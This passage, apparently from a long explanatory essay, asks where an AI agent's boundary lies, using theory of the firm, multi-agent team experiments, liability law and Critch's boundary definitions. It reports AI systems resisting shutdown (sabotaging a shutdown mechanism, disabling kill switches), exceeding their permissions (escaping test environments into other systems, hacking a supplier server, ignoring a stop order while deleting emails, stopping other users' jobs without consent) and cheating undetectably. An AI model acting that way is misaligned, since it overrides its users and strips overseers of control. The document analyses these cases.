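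On Clark's account, the summaries would stop being part of her mind if she started checking them against the applications. But she might then have more control over the assistant, since she would notice when it wrote to the wrong project, and it would probably have less control over her.

People may be least likely to check an assistant that suits them well. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* describes an investor whose trading program has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades feel like her own, so she approves them all, including some that put less informed traders at an unfair disadvantage. This theory still needs testing. A researcher could start by giving some people an assistant trained on their past choices and others a general one, adding the same bad suggestions to both, and counting how many each group approves.

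## Deciding whether agents that work for another agent are part of it

Hana and her assistant each worked for the other, but in the shoe shop, the shop agent instructs its subagents and not the reverse. The same question comes up about people who work for companies. A shop that needs boots can hire a bootmaker or buy from an independent workshop. Economists have argued since the 1930s about what difference this makes, and so about where a company (or "firm") ends.

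### Giving orders instead of paying prices

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asks why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. A worker in a firm changes departments because someone orders it, whereas people in a market change work when it pays better. Coase's explanation was that using the market has costs, since buyers have to find out prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each deal. Employment replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to obey an employer's directions, within certain limits, in return for pay. This helps most when buyers don't yet know what they will need. For example, a shop that can't predict next month's complaints would rather have someone on hand than negotiate a price for dealing with each one.

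On this account, a firm grows when it starts directing work that it could have bought, and shrinks when it goes back to buying. Coase expected growth to stop when directing one more transaction would cost as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm. A firm reaches that point because directing gets more expensive as it grows, and because a manager with more to organise makes worse use of people and materials.

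Coase's firm is therefore a lot like an agent defined by what it controls, except that the firm has to pay for control. He accepted that the firm has no sharp boundary, since an employer can direct the people it hires to a greater or lesser degree. He also noted that a contract with no limits on the employer's orders would be voluntary slavery.

### The grocer objection

In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz called it a delusion that employers have any special power to command (reprinted in Essential Scholars' *Firms Exist to Solve Problems*, 2023). They saw an employer's orders as only another contract, because an employer can fire or sue an unsatisfactory worker just as a customer can stop buying from a grocer or sue the grocer.

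A grocer who gets 99% of orders right gives the customer 0.92 bits of control over whether there are apples in the bag, which is more than the shop agent had over its subagent. This is awkward for the control rule, because if obedience makes the subagent part of the agent, it also seems to make the grocer's deliveries part of the customer.

Oliver Williamson, who had earlier studied how control weakens from one level of a company to the next, was among the economists who looked at dependence instead. Suppose Petra owns a workshop and makes boots for a shop. She could learn to make a waterproof boot that suits this shop much better than any other. Until she learns, she can sell to any shop, but afterwards this one can push for a low price because her new skill is worth less elsewhere. No contract can cover every way the shop might do this. If Petra expects this, she may never learn to make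 the boot. Bringing the two businesses under one owner looks like a solution.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, accepted that such dependence causes trouble between separate firms, but found the argument incomplete. Petra would be just as self-interested if she became an employee, so the theory has to explain why a change of owner would make her easier to deal with.

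### Who decides when the contract is silent

Grossman and Hart argue that the owner of an asset decides how it is used wherever no contract says. For example, a publisher pays a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. If the book sells unexpectedly well and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do one. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, and they define a firm as the assets it owns or controls.

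On this definition, calling someone an employee does little to determine whether they are part of the firm. Grossman and Hart treat a company's employees and outside contractors alike if the company supplies all the tools and other assets. An insurance agent who owns the list of clients is more independent than one whose company owns it, even if both work on commission. Grossman and Hart also give the example of shoemaking, where many workers sewed shoes at home in the eighteenth century and later sewed them on machines in a factory. Even if the firm paid by the piece in both cases, it was more integrated in the second because it owned more of the machines.

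Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the definition of ownership to the right to keep others from using an asset. This offers a reply to the grocer objection. A grocery's owner can dismiss one cashier and keep using the tills with the rest of the staff, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole grocery. Ownership also gives some control over people, because workers who will need an asset later have a reason to please whoever decides who may use it.

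The control tests gave no good reason to keep people out of other agents' boundaries. The property-rights definition does exclude people, because it counts only assets as parts of the firm, but this is a stipulation with no argument behind it. It is much less clear whether a subagent is more like Petra or her machine.

### When more control makes things worse

A numerical example shows why absorbing a supplier might be a mistake. Learning to make the waterproof boot would cost Petra £4,000 and bring her and the shop £6,000 between them, a net gain of £2,000. She has to pay before they agree on a price, because nobody can describe the boot well enough in advance to write a contract. Once she has learned, each side gets what it could earn without the other, and they split the rest equally.

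She also needs a stitching machine to make the boot, and the result depends on who owns it.

1. If the shop owns the machine, Petra can't make the boot for anyone else. She receives half of £6,000, which is £3,000. This is less than the £4,000 she would have to spend, so she doesn't learn.
2. If Petra owns the machine, she could make the boot for another shop and earn £4,000. Dealing with this shop adds £2,000, and she gets half of that as well. She receives 4 + (6 − 4)/2 = 5, or £5,000, so she learns and ends up £1,000 ahead.

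The shop receives the other £1,000 in the second case and nothing in the first. Absorbing Petra's workshop therefore destroys a gain of £2,000, half of which would have gone to the shop. If $x$ is what Petra could earn elsewhere, in thousands of pounds, she receives

$$x + \frac{6-x}{2} = 3 + \frac{x}{2},$$

and this covers her cost only if $x$ is more than 2. Her willingness to learn depends on being able to leave.

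The shop could buy the machine and promise to pay her £5,000 anyway. Grossman and Hart reply that an owner can't make a binding promise to interfere only when it helps, because residual rights cover exactly the decisions nobody could list beforehand. A reputation for fairness might make the promise more believable, but they point out that reputation also helps firms that stay separate.

Suppliers should not always stay independent, because ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more. Suppose it is the shop that has to spend £4,000 to design a boot for this machine, and that it could earn £4,000 from the design without Petra if it owned the machine. By the same arithmetic, the shop would spend the money only if it owned the machine.

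It can also matter which of two other people owns the asset. In Hart and Moore's example, a chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine that is useful only on one yacht, to cook for a tycoon who values the meals at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of 240, and doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns it, anyone can replace the skipper, so the chef expects half and learns. The chef owns nothing in either case. Hart and Moore also conclude that assets that are useless apart, such as a yacht's hull and its galley, should have one owner. In the shoe shop, an encrypted customer database and its key would be such a pair.

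### What changes when the worker is a program

The table compares Petra with two kinds of subagent that the shop agent might use.

| | Petra | A subagent the company runs itself | An agent rented from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Her stitching machine | Servers, passwords, the customer database and the subagent | The other company's model and servers |
| Contract | Price and delivery date | Its instructions | Terms of service and the task |
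| Specific investment | Petra pays to learn the boot | The company pays to adapt the subagent | The shop may pay to adapt someone else's agent |
| Outside option | Other shops | None, unless it gets servers or money of its own | Its owner's other customers |

Petra's problem mostly disappears for the company's own subagents because what they learn can be copied. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) describes AI agents that companies can create or end instantly and that share what they learn through software. If subagent 17 works out a supplier's peculiar invoice format, the orchestrator can give its notes to the other thirty-nine. The subagent didn't pay for the learning and can't withhold it, so the company can keep full ownership without discouraging learning. The argument that absorbing a worker may destroy value is therefore much weaker for these subagents than for people.

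The problem returns when the subagent belongs to someone else. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides for use on that platform. The platform's agent may work better there, but it may also steer users towards what suits the platform. Suppose the shop spends £4,000 teaching such an agent about its stock, and the training is useless without that agent. The shop is then in the same position as Petra without her machine. It can expect only £3,000 of a £6,000 gain, so it shouldn't spend the money.

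Ownership also works differently for things that can be copied. A company can easily keep others from using its machine, but if two companies each have a copy of the same open model, neither can stop the other from using it. Only assets that don't work as copies separate them, such as bank accounts, passwords that one of them can change, and customers' trust. By this test, the two companies are two agents even if their programs are identical.

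The right to inspect an agent's work doesn't by itself make that agent part of the one it works for. Grossman and Hart assume that a company can audit an outside supplier as thoroughly as its own subsidiary, if the contract allows it. The shop can read everything its own subagents write, and it could insist on the same from a rented one. But Grossman and Hart concede that the right to inspect is sometimes residual, and a platform may keep it. Inspection may also miss things. Hadfield and Koh warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents might cheat in ways humans can't detect, which could make other AI agents better supervisors.

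Switching off a subagent goes further than Hart and Moore's selective firing, because a bootmaker who loses a job keeps the skill, while a deleted subagent keeps nothing. This is true only while the switch works and the subagent cannot run elsewhere. Hadfield and Koh cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a swarm of OpenAI's agents that hijacked a German wiki. A subagent that could move itself to outside servers could leave, as Petra can. An engineer should then be less confident that it is part of the agent it works for, even if it is behaving well.

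Instructions to a program are also incomplete contracts, as Hadfield and Koh point out about AI training. Suppose a customer wants a refund because a dog chewed a boot, and subagent 17's instructions don't mention dogs. The orchestrator may have the right to decide, but the subagent will probably decide itself, according to habits from its training. An engineer could test who has control by giving the subagent a case its instructions don't cover, having the orchestrator overrule its choice, and checking whose decision takes effect. If the orchestrator's decision takes effect, and the orchestrator can also cut off the subagent's access to the shop's accounts while the other subagents keep working, then the orchestrator has residual control in practice.

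Yet the orchestrator holds this power only on loan. Grossman and Hart describe shareholders who control a company and delegate that control to its directors, and the company running the shop can likewise withdraw the orchestrator's passwords. By the ownership test, then, the orchestrator and its subagents are both parts of the company. That is the useful answer for a buyer valuing the business, while an engineer who has lost the passwords needs to know what the orchestrator can still command. (Who answers in law for a subagent's mistakes is a separate question from both.)

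### Will AI make firms larger or smaller?

Coase noted in 1937 that most inventions change both the costs of directing work and the costs of buying it. The telephone makes it easier to run a distant branch, but also easier to ring other companies and compare prices. Suppose the shop can produce an advert itself with £10 of organising costs, or buy one with £12 of searching and haggling costs. It produces the advert itself, and still does if AI agents halve both costs, to £5 and £6. If they instead reduce the organising costs to £7 and the searching and haggling costs to £4, it buys the advert. The shop agent makes the same comparison when it chooses between starting a subagent and paying for another company's agent.

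Shahidi and colleagues concentrate on markets, where they expect AI agents to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They expect this to change what firms make and what they buy, but they don't predict whether firms will grow or shrink. Coase's reasoning implies that firms would shrink if agents reduced only the cost of using markets. But agents can also do the monitoring inside a firm, and Shahidi and colleagues expect them to create new costs in markets. For example, if AI makes job applications easy to write, employers may receive so many that it becomes harder to pick the right person.

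Hadfield and Koh lean towards expecting larger firms. They argue that the obstacles that limit the size of human firms, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, seem specific to humans. Designers could in principle build agents that don't shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh that they discuss, a fall in the cost of combining different capabilities can suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries. Hadfield and Koh also warn that copies of one agent used everywhere may all make the same mistake at the same time.

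Their prediction depends on AI agents being easy to organise, and two experiments from 2026 give reason to doubt that this comes automatically.

### A team with one manager

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy, the project manager, split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders shared files but couldn't message each other. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

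In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would alone bring the average to $1,080. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that each program caught.

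With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. So a model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on one task, was a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would behave on another task.

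Coders on the sepsis task tended to stay within their assigned parts, even when they saw harm that they would have dealt with if working alone, so disobedience doesn't explain the result. Team members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This statistical adjustment can't prove the cause, and on the news task the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

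The attempted remedies bear on residual control because they seem to show that a decision nobody had assigned needed one particular agent with both the duty and the means to make it. Telling one coder to be responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, helped on most models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager made this the most reliable remedy. Telling every coder to take responsibility and fix any problem did not reliably close the gap. Neither did group chat, mutual review, or making coders report problems to the manager, who could read the files but had no tools to edit them.

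Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent. Opus 4.7 showed some gaps between teams and single agents, and the other models showed smaller ones. With an independent ethics lead, the Opus 4.1 teams scored higher than the single agent. All the models came from one company, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

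### A team with many users

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people and share something scarce. They compared a single agent serving everyone, which they call a coordinator, with a team in which each person had their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to get fixes into a release, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and people arranging a group order or trip. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table shows results for two Claude models when the team's agents could communicate.

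| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

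In the fourth setting, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Some of the team's problems look like the ones Hadfield and Koh expected AI to avoid. In computing teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6-sol agents did something, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. These agents presumably didn't dislike work, but the effect on the group resembles shirking. Coordination also used a lot of computation. One run through 74 of the scenarios with teams of Opus 5 agents that could communicate took about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), compared with 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together.

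Under the ownership test, this team is several agents, because each one answers to a different user. Their behaviour sometimes fits that description. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a better result for the group could still be bad for the user whose job was stopped.

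Simple changes often closed the gap, though not the same change each time. In the computing setting, the change was to add a lead with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead beat the leaderless team at every size, and with instructions to rank jobs by value they also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The agents improved even under a lead that could only advise, whereas the workers in Hart and Moore's model follow the boss because the boss controls the machines.

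In the clinic, the agents needed better instructions. When the researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on what relatives reported and book before ending the call, their success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' rate.

Letting only the lead agent check out barely helped with the group orders. Opus 5 teams that had failed kept the request 47% of the time under this rule, compared with 46% when they just tried again. The message with the request had usually gone to the agent placing the order, but that agent often checked out before the message arrived. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73%.

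These results make it hard to infer who belongs to an agent from how well a group works together. Srinivasan's coders shared a manager and a workspace and would count as parts of one firm, yet they did things that the same model mostly didn't do when working alone. Paliskara's clinic agents each served a different patient, but with three added instructions they did better than one agent in charge of everything.

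Tests of the shoe shop's original program are therefore weak evidence of how the enterprise it has become will behave. The company could copy Srinivasan's design by giving a week of old orders first to the original program alone and then to the full team of forty-one, and comparing how many misleading invoices each sends. If the team sends more, the company could give one subagent the job of checking invoices and the power to correct them before the orchestrator starts a forty-second program.

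## Separating what an agent controls from what it may use and answers for

What a system can control, what it may use, and what some person or company must answer for are three different things. A thief can control a car without having the right to drive it, and an owner who has lost the key has that right but can't control the car. If a shop's delivery driver knocks down a cyclist on a delivery, the shop usually has to pay, even though its managers weren't driving the van. Similarly, a customer who wants a refund for a misleading invoice from subagent 17 can't work out whom to ask from a list of the programs the orchestrator controls.

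### How accountants use control

Accountants already draw boundaries by control. IFRS 10 is the international accounting standard on when a parent company must include another company in its own accounts, and according to IAS Plus' *IFRS 10 — Consolidated Financial Statements* it has applied since 2013. As IFRScommunity's *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)* sets out the definition, an investor controls another company if it has all of the following:

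- power over that company
- exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement, such as a share of the profits
- the ability to use its power to affect how large those returns are.

Suppose the company behind the shoe shop buys 48% of a tannery for £1.92 million. Thousands of small shareholders own the rest, none with more than 1%, and they never act together. The shoe company therefore wins nearly every vote, can choose the managers, and receives 48% of the profits, so it controls the tannery. If the tannery has £4 million of assets and no debts, the group's accounts include the whole £4 million and record £2.08 million as belonging to the other shareholders. If a single rival owned the other 52%, the shoe company would get the same share of the profits but have no power, and the tannery would stay out of its accounts.

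The condition about returns excludes people who run things on someone else's behalf. A manager who directs the tannery for a fixed salary has a lot of power but little stake in the results. Moore's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* explains that decision makers are more likely to control the company on their own account when their pay is larger and more variable relative to the returns. This condition is similar to "care for" in Dennett's principle, because both require a stake in what happens as well as control. The shop agent's orchestrator would resemble the salaried manager, since the company gets the profits.

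The accounting boundary also grows and shrinks. The parent includes a company from the day it gains control until the day it loses it, and must reassess whether it has control if the facts change. But this boundary is drawn for people who read accounts, and it doesn't determine who pays a company's debts. A parent and its subsidiary remain separate legal persons, so a parent that includes the tannery's debts in its accounts doesn't normally have to pay them if the tannery goes bankrupt.

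### The right to control the work

Employment law uses control differently. If an employee carelessly injures someone while working, the employer usually has to pay compensation, even if it did nothing wrong, whereas an independent contractor who does the same is usually the only one liable. To decide which a worker is, courts in the United States and other common-law countries consider whether the hirer had the right to control how the work was done as well as its result. They also consider factors such as who supplied the tools, how the hirer paid, and how long the relationship lasted.

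A shop that gives its driver a van, a route and a timetable will probably count as an employer, while one that pays a courier firm to get boots to Leeds by Friday probably won't. It makes little difference if the shop's manager has never told the driver which road to take, as long as the manager had the right to. Courts don't rely on control alone, partly because it is a poor test for skilled work. A hospital can be responsible for a surgeon's mistakes even though no manager could tell the surgeon where to cut.

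Employers also answer for things they have forbidden. If the shop tells its driver never to speed, and the driver speeds and hits someone while delivering boots, the shop will probably still have to pay. It probably won't if the driver borrows the van for a weekend trip and crashes it a hundred miles away. An employer therefore answers for more than it allowed, but not for everything the employee does.

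These rules don't directly apply to subagent 17, because a program can't legally be an employee. But they do show that the right to control differs from the ability to control. An empowerment test measures the ability, while courts use the right, as does the ownership test for firms.

### Permissions, passwords and spending limits

A company can limit an AI agent through a rule in its instructions or through a limit built into the systems it uses. Suppose the shop agent's instructions allow it to spend £500 a day, but its bank card has a limit of £5,000. The agent can then spend more than it is allowed to, unless the company has the bank lower the card's limit to £500.

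Subagents can make it harder to limit what a system spends and to trace which program did what. If the orchestrator gives each of its forty subagents a card with a £500 daily limit, together they can spend £20,000 a day while every card stays within its limit. One budget for the whole team would prevent this. If the orchestrator and its subagents all use the same password for a supplier's site, an engineer can't tell which program placed an order, or lock one out without locking out the rest. Separate passwords that expire when the job ends would let the engineer do both.

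United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* recommends giving agents the minimum access they need, with explicit permissions, in isolated environments. It also recommends barriers that block a risky action until a person approves it, rather than prompts that tell the model to ask first, because instructions can become less effective over a long chain of actions. In its example, an agent's search for an old email fails, so it rewrites its search script, installs a missing component, changes something else to fix the resulting conflict, and finally reinstalls the whole system. Each step looks reasonable, but a person who asked for an email would not have meant to permit a reinstall.

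The same article mentions a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting messages from the inbox it was managing and did not comply when told to stop, although the researcher had every right to stop it. The gap between control and permission was larger in cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which some of their agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

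The three boundaries might look like this for the shoe shop. The last column gives a likely answer under ordinary legal principles, but a court could disagree.

| Thing | Can the agent control it? | May the agent use it? | Who answers if it causes harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that the company rents | Yes | Yes | The company |
| Spending between £500 and £5,000 on the card | Yes | No | The company |
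| A subagent that no longer responds to orders | No | Yes | The company |
| A courier firm's van | No | Yes, by booking it | The courier firm |
| A supplier's server that a subagent has broken into | Yes | No | Unclear: the company, the model's developer, or neither |

### Who answers for a break-in?

Suppose subagent 17 breaks into a supplier's server to look up prices and damages it, so the supplier can't trade for a day. Nobody at the shoe company or the model's developer intended this. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody being responsible under current law.

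Others, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the law on negligence and other civil wrongs and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices are both flexible enough to cover AI. But Ohm also encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if nobody proves that they were careless.

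The proposals in Congress would treat the break-in differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the hacking law to AI agents. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the bill would make an operator, here the shoe company, liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. It would make a developer liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. If the company suspected nothing and the developer's safeguards were reasonable, the supplier would get nothing under this bill.

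The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for such a supplier to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would hold the developer responsible even if the developer had taken reasonable care.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, reaches a similar result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The break-in seems to fit that description closely. The draft is not law and has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors' outline includes civil penalties and leaves states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,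 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A rule like this makes a developer pay for something it neither ordered nor saw, in a shop that another company runs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, defends strict liability by arguing that those whose activity creates the risk of a catastrophe should bear its cost. Its model bill for US states would let victims of catastrophic harm recover damages from a developer without proving negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, a developer that released its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even those caused by altered versions that it may have no control over.

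The same bill exempts the businesses that deploy a model. That seems a mistake in a case like the shoe shop's, because a company that gave subagent 17 careless permissions would have less reason to fix them. The supplier would probably get nothing under the bill anyway, since a day without trade isn't a catastrophe. The alternative model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the AI model as a product and divides the cost among developers, distributors and deployers according to what each contributed to the harm. Courts would consider the model's human control mechanisms when deciding whether it was defective. The AI LEAD Act would also apply product liability to AI developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

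The RISE Act would give developers a safe harbour from some lawsuits if they published details of their models and kept those details current. VentureBeat's *RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without checking it would remain liable to the client. This rule works much better for professionals who can read a brief before filing it than for a company where forty subagents act faster than anyone can check their work.

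Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses another option: compensation schemes that would pay victims of AI agents quickly without assigning blame. The supplier would get its money, but the shoe company and the developer would have little reason to change anything unless contributions to the fund depended on past harm.

Some rules assign duties other than payment. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. A law can make a developer pay for a model it has lost control of, but the developer can no longer switch that model off. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models may resist by disabling the switch or copying themselves elsewhere.

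The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, although *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, finds the scope of this duty legally uncertain. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Control helps determine liability under the directive, because a manufacturer that keeps control of its product after the sale, for example by sending out updates, can be liable for defects that arise later.

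### Which boundary for which decision

An engineer who has to contain the shop agent needs to know what it can control, whether or not anyone permitted it, and should include anything doubtful. If the logs don't show whether the agent still has the supplier's password, the supplier's server belongs inside the boundary until someone checks. A security auditor should compare what the agent can control with what it is allowed to use, and treat each difference as something to fix. A customer or a court needs to know who must answer for the harm, which may be a company that controlled nothing when it happened.

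Using one boundary in place of another causes problems. An engineer who contained only what the agent was allowed to use would miss the break-in. If the company answered only for what it controlled, it could reduce its liability by supervising its subagents less.

The containment boundary is an especially poor guide to moral selfhood, meaning whether something is a being whose interests count and whom others can blame. Changing a password moves the boundary but doesn't change anyone's moral standing. The boundary can also include people. If Rosa follows the agent's advice 95% of the time, the engineer is right to include her in the shutdown plan, because she might keep placing the orders it last suggested. But that doesn't make her interests the agent's or relieve her of responsibility for what she buys.

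Even if the law soon treats AI agents as responsible beings, that would settle what a court may say about subagent 17 but leave open whether anyone could wrong it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a proposal to make AI agents "legal actors" that have legal duties even if they have no rights, because courts can't easily call an action illegal when whatever performed it has no legal status.

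The United Nations University article claims that today's agents don't experience loss or genuinely bear responsibility. Whether that is true and will stay true depends on what goes on inside these systems, and how many servers they have is no evidence either way. A patient under general anaesthetic controls almost nothing, sometimes not even their own breathing, but the surgeon still owes them as much care as before.

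## Defining another agent's boundary and a violation of it

Nobody may cut an anaesthetised patient's skin without permission, even though a boundary defined by what the patient controls would enclose very little of them. Some AI safety researchers want to build AI systems that respect the boundaries of people and of groups such as families and countries. Such a system would need a way to tell where another agent's boundary lies and what counts as violating it.

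In a series of posts called «Boundaries», which began in July 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed that a boundary has to separate a living system from its surroundings, physically or by limiting the information that passes between them. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. Lakin (2023) stresses in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* that Critch doesn't mean just any rule or social norm.

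### Why bargaining needs boundaries

Critch's first argument comes from game theory, which studies how people with different aims deal with each other. When the same people meet repeatedly, a huge range of outcomes can be stable. Bargaining theory narrows the range using what each side would get if the talks failed. Petra the bootmaker, for example, could expect £5,000 of the £6,000 gain because she could earn £4,000 elsewhere with her own stitching machine.

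That calculation assumes that the shop can't touch her machine. If the shop could smash it whenever the talks went badly, Petra would have nothing to fall back on, and the same formula would give her only £3,000. John Nash, who devised one of the standard solutions to bargaining problems, wrote about this weakness in 1953. Critch argues that a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it. A home that other people may not enter protects its owner's fallback, since the owner can leave a negotiation and go there. In a war, the two sides fight over the boundaries themselves.

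Critch also thinks that boundaries are easier to agree on than preferences. An observer has to infer what people want from how they behave, but can often find a boundary by measuring how much information passes between two things. This contrast holds for people, though some programs have preferences that anyone can read in their code. Critch therefore prefers to regard boundaries as more basic than preferences when working out how AI systems should treat humanity.

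### Critch's definition

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) defines a living system by four conditions:

1. It is part of the world.
2. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which Critch calls the viscera, from everything else.
3. The boundary has an active part, which carries influence outwards, and a passive part, which carries influence inwards.
4. The interior and the boundary together make decisions in a way that keeps these four conditions true.

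For a person, the interior might be their thoughts and organs, the active boundary what their mouth and hands do, and the passive boundary what their eyes, ears and skin register. These parts don't have to be in separate places. Scott Garrabrant, who developed a related theory of agents, doubted that every part of a boundary belongs to one side, since both sides or neither might control it. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors.

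The fourth condition involves a decision rule, which takes the system's current interior, actions and perceptions and gives the probabilities of its next interior state and actions. The rule ignores the environment, so it can be perfectly accurate only if the environment affects the system solely through its perceptions. Following the rule has to leave the system intact enough for the rule to keep describing it, even if the decisions aren't good. If a paramecium's rule leads it into boiling water, for example, the rule soon stops describing it. Critch expects the world to contain many systems that meet this condition because they last longer than systems that don't.

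### Infiltration in numbers

Critch calls influence that gets in without passing through the perceptions infiltration, and influence that gets out without passing through the actions exfiltration. Let $V$ be the interior, $A$ the active boundary, $P$ the passive boundary and $E$ the environment, with a dash marking the next moment. Then

$$\text{infiltration} = I\big((V',A');\,E \mid V,A,P\big),$$

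$$\text{exfiltration} = I\big((P',E');\,V \mid A,P,E\big).$$

As before, $I$ is mutual information in bits. Infiltration measures how much learning the state of the environment would help an observer predict an agent's next thoughts and actions, if the observer already knew the agent's current thoughts, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration measures how much learning the agent's thoughts would help an observer predict the next state of the environment and the agent's next perceptions, if the observer already knew the current state of the environment and the agent's current actions and perceptions. A device that read people's minds would cause exfiltration. Critch combines the values for successive moments, for example by averaging them. The boundary is perfect if infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

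Suppose Rosa, the freelance buyer, chooses between boots and sandals each morning on a whim and is equally likely to pick either. Someone then hacks a medical implant in her brain. Each morning the hacker tosses a coin and sends the implant a signal for boots or sandals. Rosa doesn't see or feel the signal.

If the signal always works, the coin determines Rosa's choice, and nothing in her thoughts or perceptions would have predicted it. An observer who learns how the coin fell goes from complete uncertainty about her choice to none, so infiltration is 1 bit. If the signal works half the time and Rosa otherwise chooses at random, infiltration is 0.19 bits, the same as each agent's control over the shared server.

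The second figure applies if chance determines at the last moment whether the signal gets through. If a switch in the hacker's room had already determined this, the switch would be part of $E$, and infiltration would be 0.5 bits, just as control over the server was 0.5 bits when its logs recorded whose command took effect.

### Persuasion scores zero

So far, infiltration equals the hacker's control over Rosa's choice. The two differ if the shop agent simply writes to her. Its message starts in the environment but becomes one of her perceptions once she reads it. Her next thoughts depend on what she was already thinking and what she has just read. An observer who knows both learns nothing more about her choice from the rest of the environment, even if it includes proof that the agent is lying.

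| How someone influences Rosa's choice | Control | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| A signal to the implant that always works | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A signal that works half the time | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Advice that she follows 95% of the time | 0.71 bits | 0 |
| Lies that she always believes | 1 bit | 0 |

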